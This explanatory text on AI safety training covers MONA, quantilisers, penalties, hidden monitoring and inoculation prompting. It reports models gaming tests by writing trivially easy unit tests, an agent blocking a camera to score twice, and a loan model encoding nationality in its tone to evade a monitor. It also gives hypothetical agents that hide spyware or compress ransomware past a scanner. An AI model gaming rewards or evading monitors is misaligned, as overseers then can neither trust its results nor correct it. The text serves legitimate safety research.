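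DeepMind's method, MONA, tries to keep the benefits of planning without rewarding schemes that people don't understand. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action with reward that arrives many steps later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, instead score each action by

immediate reward + an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later

and ignore what actually happens later. Suppose the company's agent could hide spyware in a translation today and use it to steal a key next month. Ordinary training would pass some of the reward for the stolen coins back to the spyware. Under MONA, planting the spyware would earn only today's payment and whatever the overseer thought of it, so training would have no reason to favour it.

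Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a language model that wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, so that poor programs passed. With MONA the model earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. In a simple simulated world, an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in DeepMind's published data, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and in none after training with MONA.

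MONA acts on the training test, but it doesn't prevent a harmful action that is rewarded immediately, such as using a key that a customer has carelessly included in a document. The overseer's estimate must also come from judgement rather than from results. When the researchers based it on what a frozen copy of the model went on to achieve, the cheating returned. A company would make the same mistake if it approved its agent's plans by checking which ones had increased the wallet's balance.

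Good judgement may be hard to supply. Heath replaced the ideal overseer with a learned one and saw no cheating, but the agent did its job properly in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer. He used at most 3,072 training steps, where the original work used about a million, so too little training may explain much of the failure. MONA also rules out brilliant strategies that an overseer wouldn't recognise in advance. Partly for that reason, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

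### Choosing at random among the better ordinary actions

A maximiser picks the action with the highest score, even if no sensible person would choose it. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. The paper it announces, by Jessica Taylor, proposes a *quantiliser* instead. This agent starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as what honest translators do on a working day. It ranks them by score and chooses at random from the top fraction, q.

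A quantiliser can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the original distribution. Suppose one ordinary working day in 10,000 includes a theft, and theft always scores highest.

| Agent | Chance of theft per day | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitates ordinary behaviour (q = 100%) | 0.01% | 3.6% |
| Chooses from the top 10% | 0.1% | 31% |
| Chooses from the top 1% | 1% | 97% |
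| Maximises | 100% | 100% |

The last column, which assumes that each day's choice is independent, shows how the protection weakens with repeated choices. The company could reduce this problem by having the agent choose a plan for the whole year at once. The incentive to steal remains, but the quantiliser acts on it only occasionally.

*When to use quantilization* explains why quantilising can be the best compromise. Designers who can't say which actions are harmful can still limit how much more likely any action becomes, and a quantiliser gets the highest expected score of any agent that respects such a limit.

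The guarantee is useful only if the ordinary actions it starts from are mostly safe. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares them to a heap of apples with one rotten one, from which a random pick is probably safe, and asks where a trusted heap would come from. Records of how people have made money in cryptocurrency would include many harmful actions. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects that limiting how hard an agent optimises makes it worse at everything, and doesn't expect the approach to be worthwhile.

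### Penalties, and permission to cheat

The usual response to bad behaviour in training is to penalise it. This works for harm that overseers can reliably detect. Otherwise, the system may learn to avoid detection instead of learning to behave well. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make a profit by emailing ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. A scanner catches the malicious code, and the developers penalise the agent. The agent might then learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

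They observed something similar in an experiment on loan applications. A model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide whether to approve it using only the rewritten version. Knowing the nationality would have improved the model's score, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through its tone, which the monitor did not detect. For example, the model described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's with suspicion.

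However, the penalty may not have taught the model to conceal nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the model earned extra reward for mentioning nationality, and it still used the hidden signals. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can evade a monitor, but weak evidence that penalties cause concealment. Models trained with MONA did not use the hidden signals.

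A company could also keep some of its monitoring out of the training. If a hidden check caught the agent stealing, the company would stop the agent and investigate, instead of deducting points and continuing the training. Training would then not directly teach the agent to evade that check.

In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this exercise, instead of penalising it. Training is then less likely to turn the model into a system that breaks rules in general. In Anthropic's November 2025 study, where learning to cheat on programming tasks led to sabotage and deception, a one-line change of this kind reduced the wider misconduct by 75–90%, although the model still cheated on more than 99% of the programming tasks.

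For the coin agent, inoculation might keep a habit of billing customers twice from growing into a willingness to break into wallets. But it wouldn't stop the double billing, because the agent would still earn coins from it and training would still strengthen it. The permission also has to be limited to training, because in Vaid's experiments even a sentence that seemed to allow cheating made it much more common.
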